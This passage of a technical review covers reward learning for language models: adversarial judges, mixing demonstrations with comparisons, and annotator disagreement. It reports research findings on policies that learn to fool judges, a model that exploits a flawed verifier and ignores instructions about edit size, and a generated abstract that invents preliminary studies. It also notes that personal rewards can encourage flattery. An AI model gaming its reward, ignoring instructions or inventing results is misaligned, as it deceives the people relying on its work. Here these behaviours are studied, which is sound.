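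SFT failed almost completely at multiplication because the fine-tuned model had to write the product without any working, while the models trained by reinforcement learning could calculate step by step. The gap between SFT and RAL therefore includes the benefit of reasoning as well as any benefit of a learned reward.

### How much help the judge had

In multiplication and chemistry, each training example contains the only correct answer, so a verifier can check a model's answer by comparing two strings, without a judge. The experiments are still useful for testing whether a judge can rediscover a known rule.

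The judge could also have memorised that information. Over 3,000 steps, each of the 20,000 multiplication questions came up about 19 times, always with the correct product among the judge's examples. The policy's accuracy on new questions shows that it learned a general method, but not that the judge could check answers to questions outside its training set.

Countdown-Code is a better test because many different expressions can reach the target. But the judge's instructions stated the rules, including that a valid solution uses each number exactly once and evaluates to the target. The instructions for multiplication similarly described the example answers as exact products. Few people could write comparable rules for a good research plan. RAL trained without a verifier, but its Countdown-Code examples were solutions that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote and a verifier program had already filtered.

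### What other methods need

Several other methods train a judge and a policy together, and they differ mainly in the data they require. Cai and colleagues introduced RARO, and Damani and colleagues introduced VARL. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAD. Bou and colleagues also describe AIRL-S, a 2025 method by Jin and colleagues.

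| Method | Examples | Is there a verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | Answers | No |
| RARO | Answers | No |
| GAD | Answers from a stronger model | No |
| R-AIRL | Expert reasoning and answers | No, but it compares final answers with the expert's |
| AIRL-S | Reasoning that led to correct answers | Yes |
| VARL | Answers written by people | Yes |

RARO is the method closest to RAL, but it uses a single language model as both policy and judge. As the judge, the model receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and either tries to pick out the expert's or declares a tie. In one setting Cai and colleagues tested, the judge earns 1 for a correct pick, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. Without this option, a judge comparing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy would get random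 rewards.

On a version of Countdown in which four numbers must make 24, RARO scored 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for training with a verifier and 40.7% for SFT. RARO trailed the verifier by more on DeepMath, a set of varied maths problems, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% with RARO, 66.2% with a verifier and 42.3% with SFT. RARO's judge is always the same size as its policy. RAL also trailed a verifier on two tasks when its judge was the same size as its policy, so a larger judge might close some of RARO's gap.

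RARO also works on tasks without a verifier. In poetry writing, GPT-5 preferred the trained model's poem to the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after SFT. But the rewards swung up and down during training. Cai and colleagues had to keep old answers in the judge's training data, because otherwise the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks for fooling the judge. On DeepMath, removing those old answers lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT.

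R-AIRL learns from the expert's working as well as the answer. It labels each of the policy's attempts good if its final answer matches the expert's and bad otherwise, and it adds expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples. Both sets therefore include text by the policy, which makes it harder for the judge to rely on who wrote an example. In a test on school maths problems, labelling by final answer raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 31% to 56%. But on questions with one right answer, comparing final answers with the expert's is the same check that a verifier makes.

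Fanconi and colleagues tried three versions of the reward, which scored the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. With the best version chosen for each setting, R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine settings but did worse than training with a verifier in all nine. With Qwen2.5-7B on the school maths problems, for example, accuracy was 70.1% after SFT, 85.8% with R-AIRL and 89.0% with a verifier. Scoring every token was the least stable version and reduced accuracy in this case to 38.4%.

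A learned reward can score answers to questions that nobody has solved, which a verifier that compares answers with a known solution cannot do. When Fanconi and colleagues used R-AIRL's reward to choose among 16 attempts, accuracy improved in 26 of 27 settings. The reward can also help locate mistakes. When they inserted one error into each of a set of correct solutions, the sharpest fall in reward for the best model was within seven tokens of the error 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. However, the reward was trained on the same kinds of inserted error, so it might be worse at locating natural mistakes.

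GAD copies a stronger model, such as one available only through a paid service. According to *SODA* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, the policy first needs SFT on the stronger model's answers, and the judge needs to learn to prefer those answers to the policy's. Ye and colleagues report that GAD consistently beats SFT on the same answers and rivals the model it copies. This makes it useful for building a cheaper model, but only if a model that does the task well already exists.

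According to Bou and colleagues, AIRL-S trains a judge on reasoning that led to correct answers and adds the judge's score for each step to a reward based on whether the answer is correct. A developer therefore needs a correctness checker both to select the examples and to train the policy.

### When a judge rewards the wrong resemblance

VARL multiplies the judge's score by the verifier's result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose the judge gives a small, correct bug fix 0.8, a correct rewrite of the whole program 0.1, and a small fix that fails its tests 0.9. The rewards are 0.8, 0.1 and 0. An incorrect fix always earns less than a correct but unusual one, and among correct fixes the policy learns to prefer those that look like a person's.

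In Damani and colleagues' experiments, VARL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at fixing bugs from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on a verifier alone produced similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. On Countdown-Code, with a deliberately flawed verifier, VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while a model trained on the verifier alone learned to exploit the flaw. For stories, a language model that compared each story with a human one took the verifier's place, and VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%.

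Damani and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence against replacing verifiers with judges. They trained a bug-fixing model on the judge's score alone, and it learned to make small edits but became no better at fixing bugs. If the judge had learned to recognise correct fixes, training on its score should have raised accuracy.

Bou and colleagues offer a possible answer, arguing that a judge starts with superficial differences, such as length and format, and must learn deeper ones once the policy matches those. A larger judge and longer training would then let the process go further, and Damani and colleagues' judge was only the same size as their policy. But the tasks also differ. The product of two numbers is a single number, so a judge has little to go on except whether it is correct, whereas the style of a repaired program can let a judge score well for a long time without distinguishing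 working programs from broken ones. Repeating the bug-fixing experiment with a much larger judge would show which difference matters more.

### Writing grant abstracts

Bou and colleagues' hardest test was a task with no verifier. The policy had to write a plausible abstract for a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant proposal, given only the proposal's title. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion, and they trained on about 20,000 real abstracts.

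Evaluators tested the result by reading a title with one real and one generated abstract and trying to pick out the generated one. The human evaluators all had a PhD in a biomedical field or were studying for one. Five commercial language models took the same test. An evaluator who couldn't tell the difference would be wrong half the time.

| Who wrote the abstract | Human evaluators wrong | Model evaluators wrong |
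|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| The same policy before RAL | 44% | 4% at most |
| The same policy after SFT | Not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The model evaluators' results are the stronger evidence that RAL changed something. Their error rate rose from almost nothing to 35%, while SFT on the same abstracts had no such effect. The human results are less clear because experts, who did no better than chance against RAL, were already wrong 44% of the time before training, and the margin of error on RAL's figure is nine percentage points. The original policy had also done better than all three commercial models with the human evaluators, so RAL's lead over them isn't all due to the training.

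Training was unstable, even though Bou and colleagues added older abstracts to the judge's training data and updated the judge's scores gradually. The share of model evaluators that RAL fooled dropped several times and then recovered. Without a verifier, a developer would need outside evaluators to know when to stop training.

A more basic problem is that an abstract can look real without being true. One of RAL's abstracts, about a treatment for kidney injury, reports that preliminary studies in mice found the proposed drug more effective than the most advanced rival in development. The policy was given only a title and had run no studies. That abstract fooled all five model evaluators and most of the human ones. Real proposals usually cite preliminary results, so a judge trained on them rewards an abstract for citing some, but it cannot check whether the experiments took place.

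More training or a larger judge would not solve this, because the missing facts are in neither the title nor the abstract. Bou and colleagues propose giving real research results to both the policy and the judge. The judge could then learn that genuine abstracts agree with those results, and give lower scores to abstracts that don't. This would require examples that pair each abstract with the evidence behind it, which are much harder to collect than abstracts alone.

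## How are demonstrations, comparisons and other feedback combined in one reward model?

Developers often have several kinds of feedback on the same model, but standard RLHF first trains the policy on demonstrations, then trains the reward model only on comparisons. To learn one reward from all this feedback, we need to know how each kind depends on that reward.

### Feedback as a choice among options

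Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice. A developer has to specify the set of options $C$ that the person chose from, and the behaviour $\psi(c)$ that each option $c$ stands for. The probability of a choice is then

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\kappa\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\kappa\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

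$\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choice is random, and as $\kappa$ grows the person almost always picks the best. For two options whose rewards differ by 1, the person picks the worse one 27% of the time if $\kappa = 1$ and 5% of the time if $\kappa = 3$. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Of all the choice patterns with that average shortfall, the formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which makes the fewest further assumptions.

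The paper is about robots, but the idea carries over to text.

| Feedback | Options | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every response the person could have written | The response is among the best of these |
| Comparison | The two responses shown | The chosen response is better |
| Edit | The original and the edited version | The edited version is better |
| Thumbs-up | The response and the one the person expected | The response is better than expected |
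| Rating of 4 out of 5 | The response and a borderline case for each grade | The response is better than a borderline 4 but worse than a borderline 5 |

The first two rows are the maximum-entropy and Bradley-Terry models from earlier sections. The thumbs-up row is based on evidence that people reward and punish relative to what they expected. Suppose a response has a reward of 1 and $\kappa = 1$. A user who expected a reward of 0 clicks thumbs-up 73% of the time, and a user who expected 2 does so 27% of the time. The Kahneman-Tversky loss has a reference point for a similar reason.

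An edit could also count as a demonstration, chosen from all the edits the person might have made. That would extract more information, but it assumes that the person looked for the best possible version, which isn't true of someone who only corrected a date.

Ratings are harder to translate, and Jeon and colleagues don't cover them. If the options were the five grades and each stood for a response of that quality, the best choice would always be 5. The formula in the last row of the table avoids this by comparing the response, for each grade $k$, with an imaginary one that barely deserves that grade. If the imaginary response has reward $t_k$, the probability of a grade of at least $k$ is $\sigma\big(\kappa(r - t_k)\big)$. With $r = 1$, $\kappa = 1$, $t_4 = 0$ and $t_5 = 2$, the response gets at least a 4 in 73% of cases and a 5 in 27%, so it gets exactly a 4 in 46%.

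### One likelihood for all the feedback

If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward, we can multiply the probabilities, or equivalently add their logarithms:

$$\log P(\text{all feedback} \mid r) = \sum_i \log P(c_i \mid r, C_i, \kappa_i).$$

Each kind of feedback has its own option set and its own $\kappa$. The best reward is the one that makes all the feedback together most probable.

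The assumption of independence fails when people choose which kind of feedback to give. If a user can edit a response but clicks thumbs-down instead, the choice may mean that no small edit would have fixed it. Jeon and colleagues simulated a similar choice in a grid world containing lava, where a person could either correct a robot's path or switch it off. Accounting for the option the person passed over made the inferred reward more accurate. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, treating the choice as informative made the inferred reward much worse. Users of a chat assistant may click thumbs-down just because it is quicker than editing, so ignoring the choice is probably safer there.

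### Training the reward and policy together

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, applied this idea to language models in a method called Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It fits one reward to both demonstrations and comparisons:

$$\max_\phi \; w_D\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi^*_\phi(y \mid x)\big] + w_C\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

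Here $\pi^*_\phi$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\phi$ under the KL penalty, and $w_D$ and $w_C$ are weights that the developers set. Only the ratio of the weights affects the solution. The first term is the IRL objective for demonstrations, and the second is the usual reward-model objective.

The algorithm starts with an initial reward and policy, then repeats these steps:

1. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward, with a KL penalty.
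2. Draw a demonstration $y$ and sample a response $y'$ to the same prompt from the policy.
3. Draw a comparison from the preference data.
4. Update the reward using both.

With $\beta = 1$, the update in step 4 follows the gradient

$$w_D\big(\nabla r(y) - \nabla r(y')\big) + w_C\big(1 - \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))\big)\big(\nabla r(y_w) - \nabla r(y_l)\big),$$

where the prompts are left out for brevity. A comparison has less effect once the reward orders its two responses confidently. A demonstration always pulls with the same strength, however high its score already is. Its pull disappears only on average, once the policy produces responses like the demonstrations.

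Li and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, a bound on the average squared gradient that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound. The algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit, though a very different reward might still fit better.

### RLHF, RPO and SPAC as special cases

If $w_D = 0$, the reward no longer depends on the policy, so the algorithm can fit the reward to comparisons first and then train the policy, which is ordinary RLHF. If $w_C = 0$, only IRL from demonstrations remains.

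Other special cases replace the reward with the implicit reward, as DPO does, and drop the requirement that the policy be optimal for some separate reward. The objective is then the sum of the SFT and DPO objectives. Zeng and colleagues identify this as regularised preference optimisation (RPO), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024. RPO trains a single network and needs no sampling.

The SFT term fixes a weakness of DPO. In the earlier example, the DPO loss did not distinguish a sensible policy from a runaway one that usually gave a response nobody had seen. If the preferred response is also a demonstration, the SFT loss is 0.02 for the sensible policy and 3.02 for the runaway one, so RPO favors the sensible policy.

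Self-play with an adversarial critic (SPAC) makes the same substitution in the alternating algorithm. It contrasts each demonstration with a fresh sample from the policy, as SPIN does, and adds the DPO loss on real comparisons to the total. It therefore requires sampling but no separate reward model. Zeng and colleagues point out that SPAC's formula matches this combination, although in their experiments they classify it as a method that uses only preference data.

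### What the weights do

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and a developer has 10,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons for it. Half the demonstrations are A and half are B, but annotators prefer A in 600 of the comparisons. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the probability that the best policy produces A is a weighted average of 50% and 60%.

| Weighting | Demonstrations : comparisons | Reward of A minus reward of B | Share of A |
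|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 1 : 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Every observation counts once | 10 : 1 | 0.04 | 50.9% |
| Each dataset counts equally | 1 : 1 | 0.20 | 55% |
| A comparison counts 100 times as much as a demonstration | 1 : 10 | 0.37 | 59.1% |
| Comparisons only | 0 : 1 | 0.41 | 60% |

Li and colleagues use a smaller version of this example, with 100 demonstrations and 10 comparisons, to argue for counting every observation once. They assume that A and B are equally good. Ten comparisons would then produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 4 about three times in four by chance, so it makes sense for 100 evenly split demonstrations to outweigh them. RLHF would start from an SFT policy that gives A half the time, rely entirely on the noisy comparisons, and end with a policy that gives A 60% of the time.

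With 1,000 comparisons, this argument no longer works. If annotators had no preference, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 60% is more than six standard errors from an even split. The annotators must want something that the writers' behaviour doesn't reflect. Counting every observation once would nearly erase this well-measured preference just because there are more demonstrations. The right weights depend on which group better represents what the developer wants, which can't be determined from the number of examples.

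RLHF and AIHF also differ when writers and annotators agree. Suppose writers produce A 60% of the time and annotators prefer it 60% of the time. RLHF multiplies the odds (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so its policy gives A 69% of the time. AIHF averages the two sources and stays at 60%, which is correct if the aim is to estimate how often people favour A. If A really is better and the aim is to give good answers, the RLHF policy is preferable, although AIHF could match it with a smaller $\beta$ when training the final policy.

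### Evidence from games and robots

Researchers first combined different kinds of feedback on tasks other than language. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used both demonstrations and comparisons to learn rewards for video games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and policies trained on the learned reward outperformed those that only imitated the demonstrations. The games have official scores, so the researchers could measure success objectively.

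In robotics, Palan and colleagues (2019) and Bıyık and colleagues (2022) combined demonstrations and comparisons with Bayesian methods. According to Li and colleagues, these methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of carefully chosen features and must generate new comparison questions during learning, which takes a lot of resources. Neither the assumption nor the requirement suits a large language model trained on a fixed dataset.

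Palan and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations first, then refined it with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues tested this order in eight simulated grid worlds by letting a program ask for whichever kind of feedback would narrow the candidate rewards most. The program chose demonstrations early and comparisons later. Using both led to better decisions in new grid worlds than using demonstrations alone, and took fewer questions than using comparisons alone. A demonstration rules out many rewards because the path shown is better than every alternative, while a comparison can settle a fine distinction that no demonstration tested. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of feedback is better when people are careless.

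They also combined three kinds of feedback to teach a robot arm to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A hand-written reward worked in two training scenes but left many candidate rewards that would have led to bad behavior in two new scenes. Adding one improved path and one comparison eliminated these candidates. This experiment demonstrates the idea with a known true reward but does not test it with users.

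### Evidence from language models

Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, using 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. An independent reward model scored the results. They call the version equivalent to RPO "Direct AIHF" and the one that resembles SPAC "self-play AIHF".

| Method | Score with 5,000 comparisons | Score with 10,000 comparisons |
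|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SPIN (demonstrations only) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Self-play AIHF | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF did best in both cases. Halving the number of comparisons barely lowered its score but lowered RLHF's by a fifth. However, the demonstrations were responses that annotators had already preferred in Anthropic's comparisons, so they carried preference information that ordinary demonstrations may lack.

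In a larger test, the researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used about 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and 61,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. On six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, the average score was 63.2% for DPO, 64.3% for direct AIHF, 64.5% for self-play AIHF and 64.8% for AIHF. Adding demonstrations helped a little, but the three methods of combining them with comparisons scored about the same. The researchers could not run PPO at this size on their hardware, so they trained the AIHF policy by repeated DPO on its own best- and worst-scoring responses.

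The reward's accuracy on RewardBench is a more direct test of the reward model.

| Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIHF | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |
| Comparisons alone | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| DPO's implicit reward | about 37% | 55.9% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 51.2% |

Demonstrations account for little of the 21-point gap between AIHF and DPO. The explicit reward trained on comparisons alone is nearly as far ahead of DPO, and adding demonstrations raised the average by only 1.5 points. The whole gain came from reasoning, and it is unclear why demonstrations of general dialogue would help most there. The AIHF reward also had more training data, so some of the improvement might come from the amount of data alone.

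This test didn't involve the alternating algorithm either. Zeng and colleagues trained the reward model on the real comparisons together with the artificial pairs, whose rejected responses came from the base model. The result supports using demonstrations as extra comparisons, but doesn't show that updating the reward along with the policy improves the reward.

### Unbalanced safety data

Weights can also differ within one kind of data. Suppose a safety dataset has 9,900 examples about a common hazard and 100 about a rare one. If every example counts equally, the rare hazard contributes 1% of the training objective, and a reward model can fit the data well while scoring the rare hazard badly. Giving each rare example 99 times the weight would balance the two, but a single mislabelled rare example would then do as much damage as 99 mislabelled common ones.

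In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected balanced demonstrations for seven categories of harm and used IRL to learn a separate reward model for each. They then trained the policy with GRPO, scaling the rewards by task difficulty. They measured difficulty using the similarity between texts, as measured by a text encoder, and the reward gaps that show how the model responds to training. They report that their method, DR-IRL, was safer than all the baselines they tested and remained useful.

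Separate reward models keep common harms from outweighing rare ones, but their scores have no common scale, so a 2 for privacy and a 2 for violence may not be equally good. GRPO hides this problem when one model scores all the responses to a prompt, because it rescales the rewards for each prompt. This rescaling would also cancel any single factor that multiplied all the raw rewards for a prompt, so scaling by difficulty can only work if it is applied afterwards or differs between responses to the same prompt.

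### Different noise levels

Suppose careful annotators, with $\kappa = 2$, compare A with B, and hurried ones, with $\kappa = 0.5$, compare C with D. In both pairs, the first response has a reward 1 higher than the second. The careful group prefers A 88% of the time, and the hurried group prefers C 62% of the time. A reward model fitted with $\kappa = 1$ for everyone learns gaps of 2 and 0.5, so one gap is four times as large as the other when they should be equal.

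Changing the weights of the two datasets would not fix this. A weight changes how much the evidence counts but not the size of the gap it implies, which depends on $\kappa$. If annotators prefer A 75% of the time, counting each label ten times still gives a gap of 1.10, but setting $\kappa = 2$ gives 0.55. To estimate the two noise levels, a developer needs some pairs that both groups have judged, because otherwise hurried annotators judging a large difference look just like careful ones judging a small difference.

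AIHF has weights but no separate noise levels. In Zeng and colleagues' version, comparisons have $\kappa = 1$ and demonstrations have $\kappa = 1/\beta$, so $\beta$ controls both how far the policy can move and how reliable the writers are assumed to be. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, writers who choose A 60% of the time imply a reward gap of 0.04, while annotators who prefer A at the same rate imply a gap of 0.41.

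### Incompatible scales

A similar conflict arises if the reference policy has already learned from the demonstrations. Suppose SFT has taught it to give A 60% of the time, as the writers do. The demonstrations then imply a reward gap of zero, as in the earlier example with three responses. If annotators also prefer A 60% of the time, their comparisons still imply a gap of 0.41. The demonstration term therefore acts as an extra penalty for leaving the SFT policy. With $\beta = 1$ and each of the example's 10,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons counted once, the fitted gap is 0.04 and the policy gives A 61% of the time, compared with 69% when fitted to comparisons alone.

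This matters for the Mistral experiments because the starting model had already been through SFT on UltraChat, the same source as the demonstrations. SFT never fits its data perfectly, so the demonstrations could still teach the model what it had missed. But part of their effect may have been to limit how far the policy moved from the starting model, which could help if the reward learned from comparisons is unreliable.

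In RPO, the two losses also differ in strength. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, a comparison pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response with a strength of 0.05, while an unweighted demonstration has a strength of 1, so one demonstration counts as much as 20 comparisons. Li and colleagues tried demonstration weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, which gave average benchmark scores of 63.5%, 63.8% and 64.3%. All three were above DPO's 63.2%, so the method doesn't seem very sensitive to the weight within this range. Smaller weights scored higher, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

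Ratings can conflict with comparisons if a reward model has to predict the rating numbers directly. If people prefer five-star responses to four-star ones nine times out of ten, the comparisons imply a reward gap of 2.2, while the ratings imply a gap of 1. Learning the borderline values $t_k$ from the data removes this conflict, because a star no longer has to equal one unit of reward. Strict and lenient raters need different borderline values. If they also have different preferences, changing the scale won't reconcile them (see the next section).

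### Demonstrations that are not the best

AIHF always treats a demonstration as better than the policy's own response. Zeng and colleagues call this reasonable if the demonstrations are of high quality. But a language model wrote the UltraChat dialogues, and a policy that starts close to that model's level may soon write better answers than the ones it is supposed to imitate.

Suppose the demonstrations are all long-winded, the policy's responses are concise, and annotators prefer concise responses in 800 of 1,000 real comparisons. Adding 10,000 artificial comparisons that the long-winded demonstration always wins leaves concise responses with 800 wins out of 11,000. A reward model trained on all of them would give the long-winded style a reward 2.55 higher. It would favor concise responses, as the annotators do, only if each artificial comparison counted for less than 0.06 of a real one.

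If we treat a demonstration as a choice, it is evidence that the response was good among those its writer could have produced. Jeon and colleagues warn that option sets nobody observes are risky because we may get them wrong. AIHF can go wrong because it assumes that the writer chose from all possible responses, including the policy's. If the writer is a weaker model, it might never have been able to write the policy's answer, and then its demonstration is no evidence that the policy's answer is worse.

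A developer can check whether demonstrations are better than the policy's current responses by asking annotators to compare a few hundred of them. If the demonstrations win 90% of the time, labeling them all as preferred adds few errors. If they win only half the time, these labels are no more accurate than coin tosses, and the developer should stop using them. The developer would have to repeat the check as the policy improves, because a demonstration that was better than an early policy's response may be worse than a later policy's.

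## What reward should be learned when people disagree?

Annotators can disagree because they want different answers, even when none of them makes a mistake. Reward modelling usually treats disagreement between annotators as noise around one true reward. To train on a single reward, a developer has to combine the annotators' different preferences, and few people would deliberately choose the way the standard method combines them.

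### A cycle with no score

Suppose three annotators compare three replies to the student's professor, one brief, one formal and one warm. Each annotator has a clear ranking and always follows it.

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Warm | Brief | Formal |
| Ben | Formal | Warm | Brief |
| Chloe | Brief | Formal | Warm |

Ana and Chloe prefer the brief reply to the formal one, Ben and Chloe prefer the formal reply to the warm one, and Ana and Ben prefer the warm reply to the brief one. A person picked at random from the three therefore has each of these preferences with probability 2/3. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses this pattern to show that a group can have cyclic preferences even when each person's preferences are consistent.

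No reward fits the cycle, because the brief reply would have to score above the formal one, the formal above the warm, and the warm above the brief. If the annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the replies equal rewards and predicts a 50% split for every pair. If they never compare the warm reply with the brief one, the model gives the brief reply a reward 1.39 higher than the warm one and predicts that it would win 80% of those comparisons, when it would lose two thirds of them. Munos and colleagues prove that when pooled preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward depends on which responses the developer samples for comparison.

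### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating another response picked at random.

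The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score. At the best fit, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each reward $r_a$ is zero, which means

$$\sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b) = \sum_{b \ne a} \sigma(r_a - r_b).$$

The left side adds up the actual win rates of response $a$, and the right side adds up the predicted ones. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher actual total. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards to keep them finite, which leaves the order the same.)

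The Borda count can give one reply a higher reward than another that most annotators prefer. Suppose annotators compare a brief reply, a formal one and a warm one. 60% rank them brief, formal, warm, and 40% rank them formal, brief, warm. The brief reply wins 80% of its comparisons and the formal reply wins 70%, so the brief reply gets the higher reward. Now suppose the 40% falsely claim to prefer the warm reply to the brief one. The brief reply then wins only 60% of its comparisons, and the formal reply gets the higher reward even though most annotators prefer the brief one. Annotators can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn.

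### A mild majority against a strong minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which support low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 to the 80% of users with high incomes and +10 to the 20% with low incomes, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning it then has an average value of +1.2.

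But a comparison records which answer someone prefers, not how much they care. If all users choose the answer that is better for them, the answer that leaves out the grant wins 80% of comparisons and gets a reward 1.39 higher. With a uniform reference policy over the two answers and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy would mention the grant about once in a million answers.

Noisy choices would give some information about how much users care, but not enough here. If users followed the Bradley-Terry model with these values as rewards, leaving out the grant would still win 58% of comparisons.

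Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by their average value when comparisons have hidden context, even from unlimited comparisons. Under mild conditions, the ranking is correct if the hidden differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. This assumption is plausible for moods and slips of attention, but not for income. The researchers also caution against simply giving strong preferences more weight, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

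### Learning a range of scores

Distributional preference learning addresses disagreement by giving each response a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean and a variance and predicts choices with Thurstone's formula, so that the variance captures disagreement. Another learns a probability for each of several fixed scores. Both need only ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them.

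Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward models did not receive information about which criterion each annotator used. The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, to check whether each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The last two rows of the table use the version with fixed scores.

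| Reward | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean of the range | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Bottom 1% of the range | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the bottom of the learned range, which penalises answers that score badly under either standard. Using the mean of the range instead led to the harmful answer more often than using a single score did. The method also detected that the combined data mixed two standards. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data.

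This approach is most attractive when a bad answer could do serious harm and nobody recorded why annotators disagreed. But scoring by the bottom 1% gives a small minority something close to a veto. That is reasonable for instructions on making a weapon, but it could suppress accurate medical advice that a few annotators find offensive.

### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

The chatbot could avoid the conflict over grants by asking students about their income. With one reward for each income group, the policy could mention the grant only to the students who need it. Wiliński and colleagues used separate rewards for adults and children to train one policy, which improved for both audiences. They measured the improvement over supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much the separate rewards helped.

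If nobody recorded the groups, a program can infer them from each user's choices. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with several reward models and repeat two steps:

1. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons from its assigned users.

In an experiment with 60 simulated users from two groups, every user was in the right group after four rounds. This was an easy test because GPT-4 played all the users according to written preferences. The researchers also made it easier by fixing the number of groups in advance, while real users may not form clear groups.

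The method needs several comparisons from each user and a record of which user made them. A few can be enough if the groups differ sharply. Suppose 60% of users are in one group and 40% are in another with opposite preferences, and users choose as their group would 90% of the time. If a new user makes three choices typical of the smaller group, the probability that they belong to it rises from 40% to 99.8%.

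Personal rewards are learned from each individual's preferences, which can lead to flattery. Suppose 40% of users believe a false rumour, another 40% believe the opposite one, and 20% believe neither and prefer the truth. Each believer ranks an answer confirming their own rumour first, the truth second, and an answer confirming the opposite rumour last. The truth beats each rumour in 60% of pooled comparisons, so a pooled reward ranks it first. Personal rewards would rank a falsehood first for 80% of users. A developer could use personal rewards only for style and a shared reward for accuracy, but would then have to decide which differences are matters of style.

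### Protecting the worst-off group

Separate rewards don't resolve the conflict if the policy doesn't know who is asking. Chakraborty and colleagues propose training the policy to maximise the score of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$. At each step, the program finds the group with the lowest score and updates the policy to improve it.

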